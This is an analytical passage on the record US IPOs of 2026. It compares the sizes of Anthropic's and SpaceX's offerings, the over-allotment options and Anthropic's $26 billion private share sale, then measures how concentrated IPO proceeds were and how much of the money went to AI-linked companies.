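| $79.4 billion | Anthropic's own shares in the base deal |
| $81.3 billion | All shares in the base deal |
| $91.6 billion | Anthropic's own shares, with the option |
| $93.5 billion | All shares, with the option |
| $119.5 billion | All shares, with the option and the private sale |

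Oreskovic used $79.4 billion because the article was about how much money Anthropic would have. For an IPO tally, the right figures are $81.3 billion for the base deal and $93.5 billion for the completed deal.

Anthropic's stock closed its first day at $97.17. At that price, the banks would have paid about $14.3 billion to buy the 147 million extra shares on the exchange, instead of the $12.2 billion they paid Anthropic.

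The banks could have waited up to 30 days, though. The stock fell the next day and traded as low as $85, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026). If it had dropped below $83 while the option was still open, the banks could have supported the price by buying shares on the exchange instead of exercising the option. Carsten Hesse, who follows index changes at the bank Berenberg, called the early exercise "less positive for investors" for that reason. The banks can still buy shares, but they no longer need to obtain 147 million of them.

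The early exercise guaranteed Anthropic another $12.2 billion. SpaceX's banks had exercised their full option just as quickly, on June 15, the second day of trading, when the stock was well above the offer price.

### The $26 billion private sale

Alongside the IPO, Anthropic sold 313,253,007 Class N shares to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. They paid the IPO price of $83 a share, but their shares have no votes. The total was within $500 of $26 billion, so the companies evidently committed to a dollar amount and the IPO price determined how many shares they received. At $70 a share, they would have received about 58 million more.

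The $26 billion does not count as IPO money because the public could not buy the shares. Anthropic did not register the sale with the SEC, which a public offering would have required. Companies may sell unregistered shares to a few large investors that can protect their own interests.

Anthropic can use both kinds of money in the same way. If the seven companies had placed their orders through the underwriters, the completed IPO would have been $119.5 billion, and ownership would have been the same except for voting rights. The IPO total therefore depends partly on how a company's lawyers arrange the sale.

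The private buyers also have different reasons for investing than a pension fund or a mutual fund. They make chips, run data centers, or both, and they stand to gain when Anthropic spends money on computing, so a chip company may pay a high price for a stake in a customer. Their purchases are therefore weaker evidence than the public order book that $83 was a fair price, which is another good reason to keep the two sums separate.

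### Which IPO was the largest ever

SpaceX raised $75 billion in June in the largest IPO on record. Renaissance Capital's *SpaceX prices record-setting $75 billion IPO at $135, as expected* (2026) lists the previous record holder as Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, which raised $25.6 billion in Riyadh in 2019. The previous largest US IPO was by Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, which raised $21.8 billion in 2014.

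News outlets disagreed about whether Anthropic's IPO was larger than SpaceX's when it priced on November 18. The Associated Press called it the biggest ever, comparing Anthropic's base deal of $81.3 billion with SpaceX's base deal of $75 billion. An EconoTimes headline ranked it second, comparing Anthropic's base deal with SpaceX's completed deal of $86.25 billion. Both used accurate figures, but only the Associated Press compared the same stage of each deal. The completed deals could not be compared until Anthropic's banks decided what to do with their option.

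| Comparison | Anthropic | SpaceX | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base deals | $81.3 billion | $75.0 billion | Anthropic |
| Completed deals | $93.5 billion | $86.25 billion | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's base deal, SpaceX's completed deal | $81.3 billion | $86.25 billion | SpaceX |
| Company value at the offer price | $1.5 trillion | $1.77 trillion | SpaceX |

Since November 20, Anthropic has led SpaceX on both like-for-like comparisons of money raised, by $6.3 billion and $7.3 billion. If Anthropic's stock had fallen immediately and the banks had let their option to buy more shares lapse, Anthropic would have held the record for base deals and SpaceX the record for completed deals. SpaceX still holds the record for company value at listing.

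Some comparisons were still slightly off after Anthropic exercised its over-allotment option. 金融界's *Anthropic行使超额配股权 集资金额将达935亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, compared Anthropic's $93.5 billion before fees with SpaceX's $85.7 billion after fees, overstating Anthropic's lead by about half a billion dollars. The difference is too small to change which company raised more.

Third place depends on whether shares sold through the over-allotment option are counted. The Associated Press ranked SK Hynix third with $26.5 billion, just ahead of Saudi Aramco with $25.6 billion. But WNYC's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* gives $29.4 billion for Aramco, which is 15% more, as it would be with a fully used over-allotment option. By the size of the completed deals, Aramco is third and SK Hynix fourth. If cross-listings don't count as IPOs, SK Hynix isn't in the ranking at all.

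### Who bought the shares

By Renaissance's count, SpaceX alone raised more than all the US IPOs of 2024 and 2025 combined. Its banks had to sell all that stock in a single week, and Anthropic's banks sold even more. Both companies hired more than 20 banks, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. SpaceX's group included Mizuho of Japan, Mirae Asset of South Korea, BTG Pactual of Brazil and Santander of Spain, which have clients an American bank might not reach.

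Institutions were the main buyers of these shares, as in most IPOs. According to another Wallstreetcn headline below 杨's article, orders for SpaceX exceeded $350 billion, over four and a half times the base deal. Orders can exceed what investors are ready to spend, because funds that expect the banks to cut their orders have an incentive to ask for more shares than they want. Still, demand was high enough that the banks could choose among buyers and had no need to lower the price.

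The better evidence of demand for Anthropic's shares is that the company sold 19% more of them than it had planned, at a price above its range. A larger supply would normally push the price down, so demand must have been well above what the banks expected when they set the range. The $26 billion from the seven companies had also reduced the amount Anthropic needed to raise from the public.

Small investors were the second group. Before SpaceX's IPO, Renaissance cited press reports that the company would reserve as much as 30% of the shares for them. That would have been up to $22.5 billion of the base deal, but SpaceX's filing did not confirm the percentage. Anthropic reserved up to 20% for them, or about $16.3 billion. Neither company gave the final split when it announced the closing of its IPO.

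SpaceX also asked its banks to reserve up to 5% of the shares for certain employees and people chosen by its executives. At $135 a share, that is up to $3.75 billion of stock, more than most companies raise in an IPO. Those buyers paid the offer price, so they got guaranteed access to shares but no discount.

SpaceX offered shares to small investors in Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and seven other European countries, according to *SpaceX $75 billion IPO* (2026), a notice from Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the underwriters. Foreign institutions can often buy shares in a US offering without a local prospectus, but a company that wants to sell to the general public in another country usually has to follow that country's rules. Davis Polk called it the first US IPO with simultaneous public offerings in Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United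 Kingdom.

SpaceX offered shares across Europe under a prospectus approved by Germany's financial regulator. The prospectus capped the European part of the sale at 55,555,555 shares, a tenth of the base deal. At $135 a share, that came to $7.5 billion, which would have been one of the year's largest IPOs by itself. In Japan, SpaceX filed a separate registration statement and sold through three local brokers. Australians had to submit an application form by a deadline.

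Many of the first buyers soon sold their shares. Reuters reported that more than 800 million Anthropic shares changed hands on the first day of trading, equal to about 70% of the shares sold in the completed IPO. Some shares must have traded several times, so fewer than 70% of the IPO shares found new owners, but a list of who received shares at $83 would still have been out of date by that evening.

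### Index funds and their rules

An index fund holds the stocks in a published index, such as the S&P 500, in roughly the same proportions as the index. When the index provider adds a stock, the funds that follow the index have to buy it. They normally buy on the exchange after the IPO, so their money goes to earlier buyers and does not add to the IPO's proceeds. But the expected buying can still help an IPO, because investors may be more willing to order shares at $135 if index funds will soon have to buy the same stock regardless of its price.

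Several index providers changed their rules in 2026 so that newly listed companies could join their indexes sooner. Under Nasdaq's new "fast-entry" rule, SpaceX qualified to join the Nasdaq-100 after fifteen days of trading, according to *SpaceX's IPO filing*, a news report from May. Funds that follow the index would have had to buy the stock in early July, less than a month after the IPO. *Initial public offering of SpaceX*, an encyclopedia article, adds that FTSE Russell changed its rules to let SpaceX into its US and global indexes sooner. S&P planned a similar change for two indexes that cover the whole US market.

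S&P refused to do the same for the S&P 500. On June 4, a week before SpaceX priced its shares, S&P confirmed that a company must show a profit both in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined. SpaceX had lost $4.9 billion in 2025. Anthropic had the same problem in November, with a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of the year, though Oreskovic attributed most of the loss to how the company accounts for its convertible notes. Neither company was in the S&P 500 when Anthropic began trading.

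Nasdaq had a commercial reason to be more welcoming. It runs both the exchange and the Nasdaq-100, and only companies listed on the exchange can join the index. It can therefore offer quick entry to the index to a company choosing between Nasdaq and the NYSE. After Anthropic's debut, Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, named the index business as one reason for the exchange's lead in listings. Owen Lau, an analyst at Clear Street, also cited it and called the NYSE's position "a very hard problem" to solve.

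## Measuring how much of the money came from a few offerings

SpaceX accounts for 54% of Nasdaq's $140 billion total for the year through July 10, and SK Hynix accounts for 19%. Roughly 70 other companies raised the remaining $38.5 billion. Analysts also describe this imbalance with averages, medians and a concentration index. The choice of measure affects the conclusion, because from July to November the index fell while ordinary companies' share of the money shrank.

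### The largest offerings and what remains without them

The simplest measure is the largest offering's share of the total, but this varies widely with the period. SpaceX raised 88% of the money in June, when 19 IPOs raised $97.9 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Nasdaq's figures put its share at 74% for the second quarter and 54% through July 10. A much smaller offering can account for just as large a share of a single month. SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion of July's $29.3 billion, or 90%, according to Renaissance Capital (2026).

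The largest share also doesn't show how the rest of the money was divided. SpaceX would still have 54% if fifty companies had raised the $26.5 billion that went to SK Hynix. Together, SpaceX and SK Hynix account for 72.5%. Cerebras, in third place with $5.55 billion, adds only four percentage points, bringing the total to 76.5%, so it makes sense to speak of two dominant offerings in July.

Smith (2026), in *US IPO Weekly Winners & Losers*, noted that US IPOs had raised more in 30 days than in the four years from 2022 to 2025. Renaissance put the four-year total at $100.8 billion. SpaceX and SK Hynix together raised $101.5 billion, so the comparison would hold even if no other company had gone public in those 30 days.

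Subtracting the largest offerings from the total leaves a dollar amount, which is easier to compare with other years than a percentage. Nasdaq's total falls to $65 billion without SpaceX and to $38.5 billion without both SpaceX and SK Hynix. A fair comparison requires subtracting the same number of offerings from each year, because every year has a largest IPO.

The remainder doesn't show what other companies would have raised if SpaceX had stayed private. Some investors probably passed over smaller IPOs to buy SpaceX, while others may have become interested in new stocks because of it. The totals can't separate these opposing effects.

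### Mean and median size

Nasdaq counted 68 IPOs in the first half, which raised an average of $1.6 billion each. Without SpaceX, the average drops to about $540 million. S&P Global counted only 12 operating companies that raised more than $1 billion, even with over-allotment shares included.

The median, the size of the middle deal, has the opposite weakness. It would be the same if SpaceX had raised $7.5 billion instead of $75 billion, because SpaceX would still be larger than the middle deal. The median describes a typical IPO but is almost useless for showing whether a giant one dominates the total.

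The mean can be far above the median because a few offerings were very large or because many were very small. Renaissance Capital's figures for 2021 imply a mean of $359 million, about twice the median of $176 million. In 2025 the mean was $218 million, more than fourteen times the median of $15 million. Most of the increase in this ratio came from the many tiny companies that went public in 2025. The year's largest IPO, by the medical supplier Medline, raised only 14% of the total.

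S&P counted 74 operating-company IPOs in the first half of 2026, down from 102 in the first half of 2025. Their average size nearly quadrupled, from $162.1 million to $598.7 million, even with SpaceX left out of the 2026 average. Fewer small IPOs explain little of this increase. Even if the 28 smallest IPOs in the first half of 2025 had raised nothing, dropping them would lift that period's average only to about $223 million. Without Cerebras, the 2026 average is still about $518 million.

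Marketplace's *Why have IPOs gotten so huge?* (2026) attributes the growth in deal size partly to private capital. Companies can now raise so much money privately that they often wait longer to go public and are larger when they do. In May, for example, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private round, more than all US IPOs raised in 2025, at a valuation of $965 billion. When companies like this list, each can raise as much as all IPOs do in an ordinary year.

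### The Herfindahl index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which takes every deal into account. To calculate it, square each deal's share of the total and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If four companies each raise a quarter of the money, H is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. The inverse, 1/H, is 4, the number of equal-sized deals that would give the same concentration. If one company raises 97% and the other three raise 1% each, H rises to about 0.94 and its inverse falls to about 1.06, which means the money is almost as concentrated as if there were only one deal.

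For Nasdaq's July figures, the two largest deals contribute:

- SpaceX: 0.536² = 0.287
- SK Hynix: 0.189² = 0.036

These add up to 0.323. Calculating the exact figure for the others would require the size of every deal, but we can set an upper limit. None of them raised more than Cerebras, which had 4% of the total, and together they had 27.5%, so the squares of their shares add up to at most 0.04 × 0.275, or 0.011. The index is therefore between 0.323 and 0.334, equivalent to about three equal-sized deals.

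Antitrust agencies use the same index to judge whether too few firms control a market. They usually use a scale up to 10,000, on which 0.33 becomes 3,300 and would count as highly concentrated under their guidelines. That label doesn't apply to IPOs, because a company normally goes public only once, and the size of SpaceX's offering in June gave it no control over the next year's offerings.

The Herfindahl index squares each offering's share of the money raised, so small deals barely affect it. If 700 companies instead of 70 had shared the $38.5 billion, the index would have fallen by at most 0.011, even though the market would have been very different for a small company seeking money.

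### From July to November

Renaissance Capital's figures plus Anthropic's base deal give a November total of at least $227.3 billion, not counting other companies' IPOs after September 8. This total can be compared with Nasdaq's July count because it follows the same rules.

Dealogic's total of $234.8 billion provides a check under different rules, with over-allotment shares in and SK Hynix out.

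| | Renaissance, mid-July | Renaissance plus Anthropic, November | Dealogic with Anthropic's option, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $141.2 billion | At least $227.3 billion | $234.8 billion |
| Anthropic | Not yet public | 36% | 40% |
| SpaceX | 53% | 33% | 37% |
| SK Hynix | 19% | 12% | Not counted |
| All other companies | $39.7 billion (28%) | At least $44.5 billion (20%) | $55.0 billion (23%) |
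| Herfindahl index | About 0.32 | About 0.25 | About 0.30 |
| Equivalent number of equal-sized deals | About 3.1 | About 4 | About 3.4 |

In Renaissance's figures, the share of the money that went to companies other than the megadeals fell from 28% to 20%. The largest offering's share also fell, from 53% to 36%, as did the Herfindahl index, and these two declines suggest that the money had become less concentrated. Anthropic had joined SpaceX with an offering of similar size, which divided the money more evenly among the megadeals but left a smaller share for other companies.

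The missing autumn IPOs don't change this. If other companies had raised another $10 billion after September 8, their share would be 23%, still well below July's 28%. The remainder is more useful than the index for judging whether the record reflects a broad market.

Excluding SpaceX and Anthropic also shrinks Nasdaq's lead over the NYSE. With them included, Nasdaq IPOs had raised almost ten times as much as NYSE IPOs, according to Dealogic's November 19 figures, reported by EconoTimes. The other 62 Nasdaq IPOs raised about $34 billion, compared with $20.8 billion from 42 IPOs on the NYSE. That is an average of about $550 million per IPO on Nasdaq and $495 million on the NYSE.

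### 2021 and years with one dominant deal

Rivian, an electric truck maker, had the largest IPO of 2021. It sold 153 million shares at $78 each and raised $11.9 billion, 8% of the year's $142.4 billion total. Coupang, a South Korean online retailer, came second with about $4.6 billion. The three largest offerings together raised less than 15% of the total.

In 2014, Alibaba raised about a quarter of the year's total, and the next-largest IPO, by the bank Citizens Financial, raised only about $3 billion. The money was even more concentrated in 2012, when Facebook raised $16 billion of the $43.1 billion total. The table uses Renaissance's annual totals and base deal sizes throughout. The last column gives a range or a limit where it is calculated from the sizes of only the largest deals.

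| Year | Total | Largest IPO | Its share | Total without it | Equivalent number of equal-sized deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $43.1 billion | Facebook, $16.0 billion | 37% | $27.1 billion | At most 7 |
| 2014 | $85.3 billion | Alibaba, $21.8 billion | 26% | $63.5 billion | 11 to 15 |
| 2021 | $142.4 billion | Rivian, $11.9 billion | 8% | $130.5 billion | At least 27 |
| 2025 | $44.0 billion | Medline, $6.3 billion | 14% | $37.7 billion | 24 to 33 |
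| 2026, to November | At least $227.3 billion | Anthropic, $81.3 billion | 36% | At least $146.0 billion | About 4 |

2026 has the lowest equivalent number of deals in the table because it had two very large offerings, Anthropic and SpaceX. Its largest offering accounted for a slightly smaller share of the year's total than Facebook's did in 2012, but no other offering in 2012 was close to Facebook's in size.

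Removing only Anthropic also leaves $146 billion, more than was raised in all of 2021. But removing the three largest offerings from each year leaves about $121 billion for 2021 and at least $44.5 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is similar to 2021's only if it includes SpaceX, Anthropic or both.

Concentration has also risen worldwide. Global IPO proceeds rose 143% in 2026 while the number of IPOs fell 13%, according to EY figures reported in *报告显示：全球募资额同比大幅增长 头部项目集中度显著提升* (孙, 2026). The ten largest offerings raised 680% more than the ten largest of 2025, which implies that their share of global proceeds more than tripled (7.8 ÷ 2.43 ≈ 3.2). EY attributed the rise in the global total to the three American megadeals, though four of the ten largest offerings were by companies from mainland China.

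### Shares that don't match their totals

A percentage is wrong if the offering and the total follow different rules. The most common mismatch involves over-allotment shares, because news reports give SpaceX's proceeds both with and without them. For the first half of 2026, the possible combinations put SpaceX's share anywhere from 49% to 78%:

| SpaceX's proceeds | First-half total | Share | Same rules? |
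|---|---|---|---|
| $75.0 billion | $114.7 billion (Renaissance) | 65% | Yes, without SPACs |
| $86.2 billion | $129.9 billion (S&P Global, SPACs removed) | 66% | Yes, without SPACs |
| $75.0 billion | $135.3 billion (PwC) | 55% | Yes, with SPACs |
| $86.2 billion | $153.3 billion (S&P Global) | 56% | Yes, with SPACs |
| $86.2 billion | $111 billion (Nasdaq) | 78% | No, over-allotment shares only in SpaceX's proceeds |
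| $75.0 billion | $153.3 billion (S&P Global) | 49% | No, over-allotment shares only in the total |

Over-allotment shares barely affect SpaceX's percentage of IPO money if its proceeds and the market total both include them or both leave them out. Counting SPACs, which are shell companies, in the total lowers that percentage by about ten points, even when the calculation is correct. S&P's widely reported 56.2% is a share of all IPO money, including what SPACs raised. SpaceX accounted for about two-thirds of the money raised by operating companies.

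SPACs distort comparisons between years more. S&P's 56.2% for 2026 is a share of a total that includes SPACs, while Rivian's 8% is a share of a total that excludes them. Counting SPACs in both years lowers Rivian's share to about 4%, so comparing 56.2% with 8% makes 2026 look less exceptional than it was.

Counting the private sale that accompanied Anthropic's IPO as part of the IPO would be a similar mistake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) includes the sale in its headline sum, and dividing that sum by Dealogic's IPO total would give Anthropic a share of 51% instead of 40%.

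The three completed megadeals account for 79% of the money raised when SK Hynix's $26.5 billion is included in both their sum and the overall total. Dealogic's $234.8 billion total excludes SK Hynix, so dividing the sum of the three deals by that figure gives 88%, which is too high.

When two totals are close, their ranking can change even if the figures are consistent. On July 12, S&P wrote that SpaceX's $86.2 billion would rank fourth among annual US IPO totals since 2001. Four days later, it put SpaceX third. The 2020 total may explain the change. Renaissance counted $78.2 billion for that year, and adding 10% for over-allotment shares would make it about $86 billion, so a small change in what S&P counted could have moved 2020 from above SpaceX to below it.

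### How strong the rest of the market was

Other companies also did well in the second quarter of 2026. Even without SpaceX, IPOs raised $29.8 billion that quarter, according to Renaissance Capital. The previous high since 2021 was the third quarter of 2025, when Renaissance Capital (2025) counted $15.3 billion from 64 IPOs. The 47 companies other than SpaceX thus raised almost twice that amount. Without Cerebras as well, the total is still more than $24 billion.

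"The largest since 2021" is a low standard, though. In the quarterly figures of Renaissance Capital (2026), no quarter from the start of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 exceeded that $15.3 billion, and most were below $9 billion. The quarterly average in 2021 was $35.6 billion. Without SpaceX, the second quarter of 2026 would have been below that average, with about half as many IPOs as a typical quarter in 2021.

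Much of the $29.8 billion also came from a few companies. Nine of the 47 raised at least $1 billion each. Cerebras and the industrial company Innio together raised about $8 billion, so the nine must have raised at least $15 billion, and the other 38 less than $15 billion. In the third quarter of 2025, four companies raised more than $1 billion each, and the other 60 raised about $10.5 billion. Smaller offerings may have raised more money in 2026 than in 2025, but there were far fewer of them.

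The strength did not carry over into July. Apart from SK Hynix, seven companies raised $2.8 billion that month, compared with a ten-year July average of $4.7 billion. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the average includes any large deals from those years while the $2.8 billion excludes the month's largest offering. There were also only eight IPOs, compared with the usual 20 or so.

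In 2026, companies outside the three megadeals have raised at least $44.5 billion by Renaissance's count, slightly more than all US IPOs raised in 2025. Excluding each year's three largest offerings, the 2026 total is about 29% higher than 2025's and a little over a third of 2021's.

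## Deciding which offerings were AI-linked

AI-linked companies raised between 4% and 79% of Nasdaq's July total of $140 billion, depending on the definition. Most of that range comes from whether SpaceX is counted as an AI company or as a rocket and satellite company.

Companies that file with the SEC carry a four-digit industry code from the Standard Industrial Classification, which the government last revised in 1987 and which has no entry for AI. The code on the cover of SpaceX's prospectus is 7370, for computer programming and data processing, although the system has a separate code for makers of missiles and space vehicles. Renaissance Capital classifies SpaceX as an industrial company. Either choice is defensible, but neither shows how much of the $75 billion was related to AI.

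### Three tests

Three tests, from strict to loose, give a clearer answer:

- **Narrow:** the company's main business is selling AI models or AI chips.
- **Middle:** most of the company's growth or planned spending is for AI.
- **Broad:** the company supplies power, buildings or equipment to AI data centers.

A company that passes a stricter test also passes the looser ones. Using AI is not enough to pass any of the three, so a restaurant chain that schedules its staff with AI software fails them all.

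Without the words "main business," SpaceX would pass the narrow test because it sells subscriptions to Grok, its AI model. The "or" in the middle test also matters, because a company can grow in one business while spending most of its money on another.

The middle test is the best guide to how much of the record depended on AI, because it is based on what companies raised money for. The narrow test excludes companies that raise billions to build AI data centers but earn their revenue from other businesses, while the broad test includes companies that would have plenty of customers without AI.

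### What SpaceX does and where it spends

SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, four months before the IPO. xAI had acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025. The prospectus divides the combined company into three segments. Space launches rockets for customers, Connectivity is mostly the Starlink satellite internet service, and AI contains Grok, X and the data centers. Because Musk controlled all these companies, the accounts combine their results for earlier years as well.

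| | Space | Connectivity | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $11.4 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Increase in revenue over 2024 | $0.3 billion | $3.8 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Operating profit or loss, 2025 | −$0.7 billion | $4.4 billion | −$6.4 billion |
| Capital spending, 2025 | $3.8 billion | $4.2 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Capital spending, first quarter of 2026 | $1.1 billion | $1.3 billion | $7.7 billion |

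SpaceX's 2025 revenue supports classifying it as a satellite company. Starlink's segment brought in 61% of revenue and more than four-fifths of the growth, and it was the only segment with an operating profit. AI brought in 17% of revenue. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* describes Starlink as effectively subsidizing xAI.

Even the 17% overstates the AI business. According to the prospectus, substantially all of the AI segment's revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from advertising, subscriptions and data licensing on X, formerly Twitter. The segment took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, which Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) puts at about a third less than Twitter alone once took in per quarter.

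SpaceX's capital spending supports classifying its offering as AI-linked. AI accounted for 61% of that spending in 2025 and 76% in the first quarter of 2026, a shift that Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* calls a massive change of strategy. The AI segment spent more on equipment and buildings in 2025 than the just over $9 billion of equity SpaceX had raised for rockets and satellites since its founding in 2002.

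SpaceX had also begun to rent out its data centers. In May 2026 it agreed to give Anthropic access to about 325,000 Nvidia processors for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. But after the first three months, either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

### What the SpaceX money was for

The prospectus lists four uses for the proceeds:

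1. Expanding AI computing infrastructure
2. Improving launch sites and rockets
3. Enlarging the satellite constellations
4. General corporate purposes, with whatever remains

SpaceX listed AI first among its planned uses of the money, but it gave no amounts and reserved "significant flexibility" over the spending. It also said it could move money from data centers to other segments if it needed less computing than expected. The order of the list is therefore weak evidence that the offering was AI-linked.

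In March 2026 SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until a company finds longer-term money, to repay older debts of the social network X and the AI company xAI. The loan agreement required SpaceX to put the IPO proceeds toward repaying the loan within six months, although it could also refinance with new debt. This repayment isn't on SpaceX's list of uses for the proceeds. If SpaceX repaid the full amount from the IPO, 27% of the $74.4 billion it expected to receive in effect went toward those older debts.

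The best argument for calling SpaceX's $75 billion offering an AI offering is that its rocket and satellite businesses hardly needed the money. Those two segments, Space and Connectivity, together earned $7.8 billion in 2025 on SpaceX's adjusted version of EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization), a rough measure of the cash a business generates. That nearly covered their capital spending of $8.0 billion. They also had large plans, including a purchase of radio spectrum that could take up to $8.5 billion in cash, but nothing in the two segments explains an offering of this size.

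Events since the IPO have strengthened this reading. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that AI revenue passed Starlink's in the third quarter, helped by computing leases, Grok and the purchase of Cursor, a maker of AI coding software. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) gives the segment's revenue a year earlier as $813 million. At the third quarter's rate of capital spending, the segment would use up the $85.7 billion from the completed IPO in about five quarters.

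SpaceX therefore passes the middle test on spending, although it failed on growth at the time of the IPO. It fails the narrow test even on the third-quarter figures. If Anthropic paid the full monthly fee, about half of the segment's revenue that quarter came from renting computers to Anthropic, not from selling AI models or chips.

### SK Hynix and Anthropic

Anthropic is the simplest of the megadeals. It sells access to its Claude models, so it passes all three tests.

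SK Hynix is harder to classify. It makes memory chips, and Estrada describes it as a key supplier to Nvidia, whose processors run most AI data centers. AI processors need fast memory beside them to supply them with data, and this demand has driven much of the growth in the memory business. But SK Hynix also makes memory for phones, laptops and ordinary servers, which people would buy even without AI. It passes the middle test because of its growth, but it fails the narrow test because "AI chips" here means only processors.

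Investors treated SK Hynix as an AI stock. When its record quarterly profit fell short of forecasts in late July, chip stocks around the world fell in response, according to ION Analytics' *US IPO market eyes post-Labor Day window with optimism, lessons learned*. This is evidence that investors linked the company to AI, though chip stocks also fell together long before AI became important.

### The other billion-dollar IPOs

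S&P Global counted 12 IPOs above $1 billion by operating companies in the first half, including five in technology and five in industrials. These sector labels are a poor guide to which companies were AI-linked, since several of the industrial companies sell equipment that data centers need. The table covers the best-known of these IPOs and two from July, and shows the strictest test that each company passes. Where the table gives two sums, the larger includes the over-allotment option.

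| Company | Raised | Business | Strictest test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | $5.55 billion, or $6.4 billion | AI chips | Narrow |
| Innio | $2.43 billion, or $2.8 billion | Gas engines that generate electricity | Broad |
| Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust | $1.75 billion | Data center real estate | Broad |
| Bending Spoons | $1.7 billion | Consumer apps and software | None |
| Csquare | $1.2 billion | Data centers | Broad |
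| Forgent | Over $1 billion | Electrical equipment | Broad |
| Quantinuum | Over $1 billion | Quantum computers | None |
| Jersey Mike's | $1.0 billion | Sandwich shops | None |

Cerebras is the only one of the eight that passes the narrow test. It designs very large processors for training and running AI models. Investor demand for its shares was so strong that the company priced them well above a range it had already raised, 杨 (2026) reported in *SpaceX领衔，美国上半年股票发售额达2510亿美元，创历史新高*.

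Csquare, a data center operator owned by the investment firm Brookfield, could arguably pass the middle test. 杨's article describes its listing as closely tied to AI. But data center operators also house ordinary computers for banks, hospitals and retailers, so it is safer to place Csquare under the broad test.

Innio and Forgent are similarly hard to classify because data centers buy generators and electrical equipment, but so do factories and power companies. Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 1Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026) reports that Forgent was the only IPO above $1 billion that quarter and that investors were looking for "AI-resistant" businesses, especially in power infrastructure. The term describes companies that AI is unlikely to put out of business. A maker of electrical equipment can be both AI-resistant and AI-linked, because AI software can't replace the transformers that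 AI data centers need.

Quantinuum builds quantum computers, which work on different physical principles from the machines that run today's AI. Some investors may have bought its shares as a bet on advanced computing, but it sells neither AI nor supplies for AI data centers. Bending Spoons buys and runs consumer apps.

Other companies had no plausible connection to AI. Besides Jersey Mike's, the clearest cases are in consumer goods and biotech:

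- Reformation, which also went public in July, sells women's clothing.
- Veradermics develops treatments for skin and hair conditions.
- Hemab Therapeutics develops drugs for bleeding disorders.

### The AI-linked share of the money

The July shares use Nasdaq's $140 billion total as the denominator. The November shares are calculated with two denominators, at least $227.3 billion based on Renaissance's figures and Dealogic's $234.8 billion, which excludes SK Hynix. Each numerator follows the same counting rules as its denominator.

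| Test | July 10, Nasdaq | November, Renaissance plus Anthropic | November, Dealogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4% | 38% | 43% |
| Middle | 76% | 83% | 79% |
| Broad | 79% | 86% | 82% |

Only Cerebras passes the narrow test in July. The middle figure adds SpaceX and SK Hynix, and the broad figure also adds Innio and Forgent. The July calculation leaves out Blackstone's trust, which Nasdaq's economists may have treated as a fund. Including it would bring the broad share to 80%.

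Anthropic's offering changed the narrow figure most, raising it from 4% to about 40%. Until that offering in November, companies selling AI itself had raised very little in the public market, and a sceptic could argue that the boom was in rockets, satellites and memory.

SpaceX's classification alone moves the July figure by 54 percentage points, whichever test a reader prefers. A compromise is to divide its $75 billion between AI and everything else, but the answer then depends on what to divide it by:

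| How to count SpaceX's $75 billion | AI-linked share in July, middle test |
|---|---|
| All of it as AI | 76% |
| In proportion to capital spending, first quarter of 2026 | 64% |
| In proportion to revenue, 2025 | 32% |
| None of it as AI | 23% |

Capital spending is a better basis than last year's revenue for deciding which offerings were AI-linked, because the purpose of an IPO is to pay for future investment. By that measure, AI-linked companies raised almost two-thirds of the IPO money through July 10.

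Whether SpaceX counted as AI-linked mattered less by November, because other AI-linked offerings had raised about half of the year's money. On the Renaissance figures, classing SpaceX as a rocket company lowers the middle estimate of the AI-linked share from 83% to 50%.

### The AI-linked share of companies

The number of companies gives a very different picture:

| Test | July 10, of about 72 IPOs | November, of Dealogic's 106 IPOs |
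|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 | 2 |
| Middle | 3 | 3 |
| Broad | 5 | 7 |

In Dealogic's November data, reported by EconoTimes, seven companies made up less than 7% of the IPOs but raised 82% of the money.

These counts are minimums because they cover only offerings of about $1 billion or more, and some smaller companies surely pass one of the tests. Swarmer, which makes software for controlling groups of drones, is a likely example.

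How small companies are classified can change the AI-linked share of IPOs far more than the AI-linked share of money raised. If a third of the companies outside July's broad group were AI-linked and raised a third of the remaining $29.5 billion, the broad share of the money would rise from 79% to 86%, while the share of companies would rise from 7% to 38%. The dollar figures are therefore reliable enough to use, but the company counts support only the weaker claim that a handful of AI-linked companies raised most of the money.

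### Why AI companies needed so much equity

AI companies have to pay for chips, buildings and electricity before customers pay for the service. SpaceX told investors to expect several years of investment before its AI segment earned a steady profit, even on an adjusted basis.

SpaceX had limited room to borrow for this because its bridge loan capped net debt at 3.75 times yearly EBITDA. Based on SpaceX's own adjusted figures, the cap was about $22 billion at the end of March. SpaceX already owed about $16 billion under the loan's formula, which subtracts most of the company's cash from its debts. It could have borrowed roughly $7 billion more, less than the AI segment had just spent in three months. The loan may define EBITDA a little differently, but no likely definition would have left room for $75 billion. Selling shares raised that money without adding to the debt.

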